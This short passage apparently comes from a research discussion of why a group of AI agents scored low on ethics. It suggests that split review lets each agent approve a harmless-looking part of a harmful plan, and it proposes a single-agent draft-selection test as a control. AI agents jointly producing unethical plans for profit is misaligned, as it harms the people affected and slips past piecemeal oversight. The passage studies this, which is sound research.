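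Another possibility is that no member sees the whole plan, so each approves a part that looks harmless. Testing a single agent that writes five drafts and keeps the most profitable one would help separate these explanations. If it scored as low on ethics as the group, selecting drafts for profit would be enough to explain the result.
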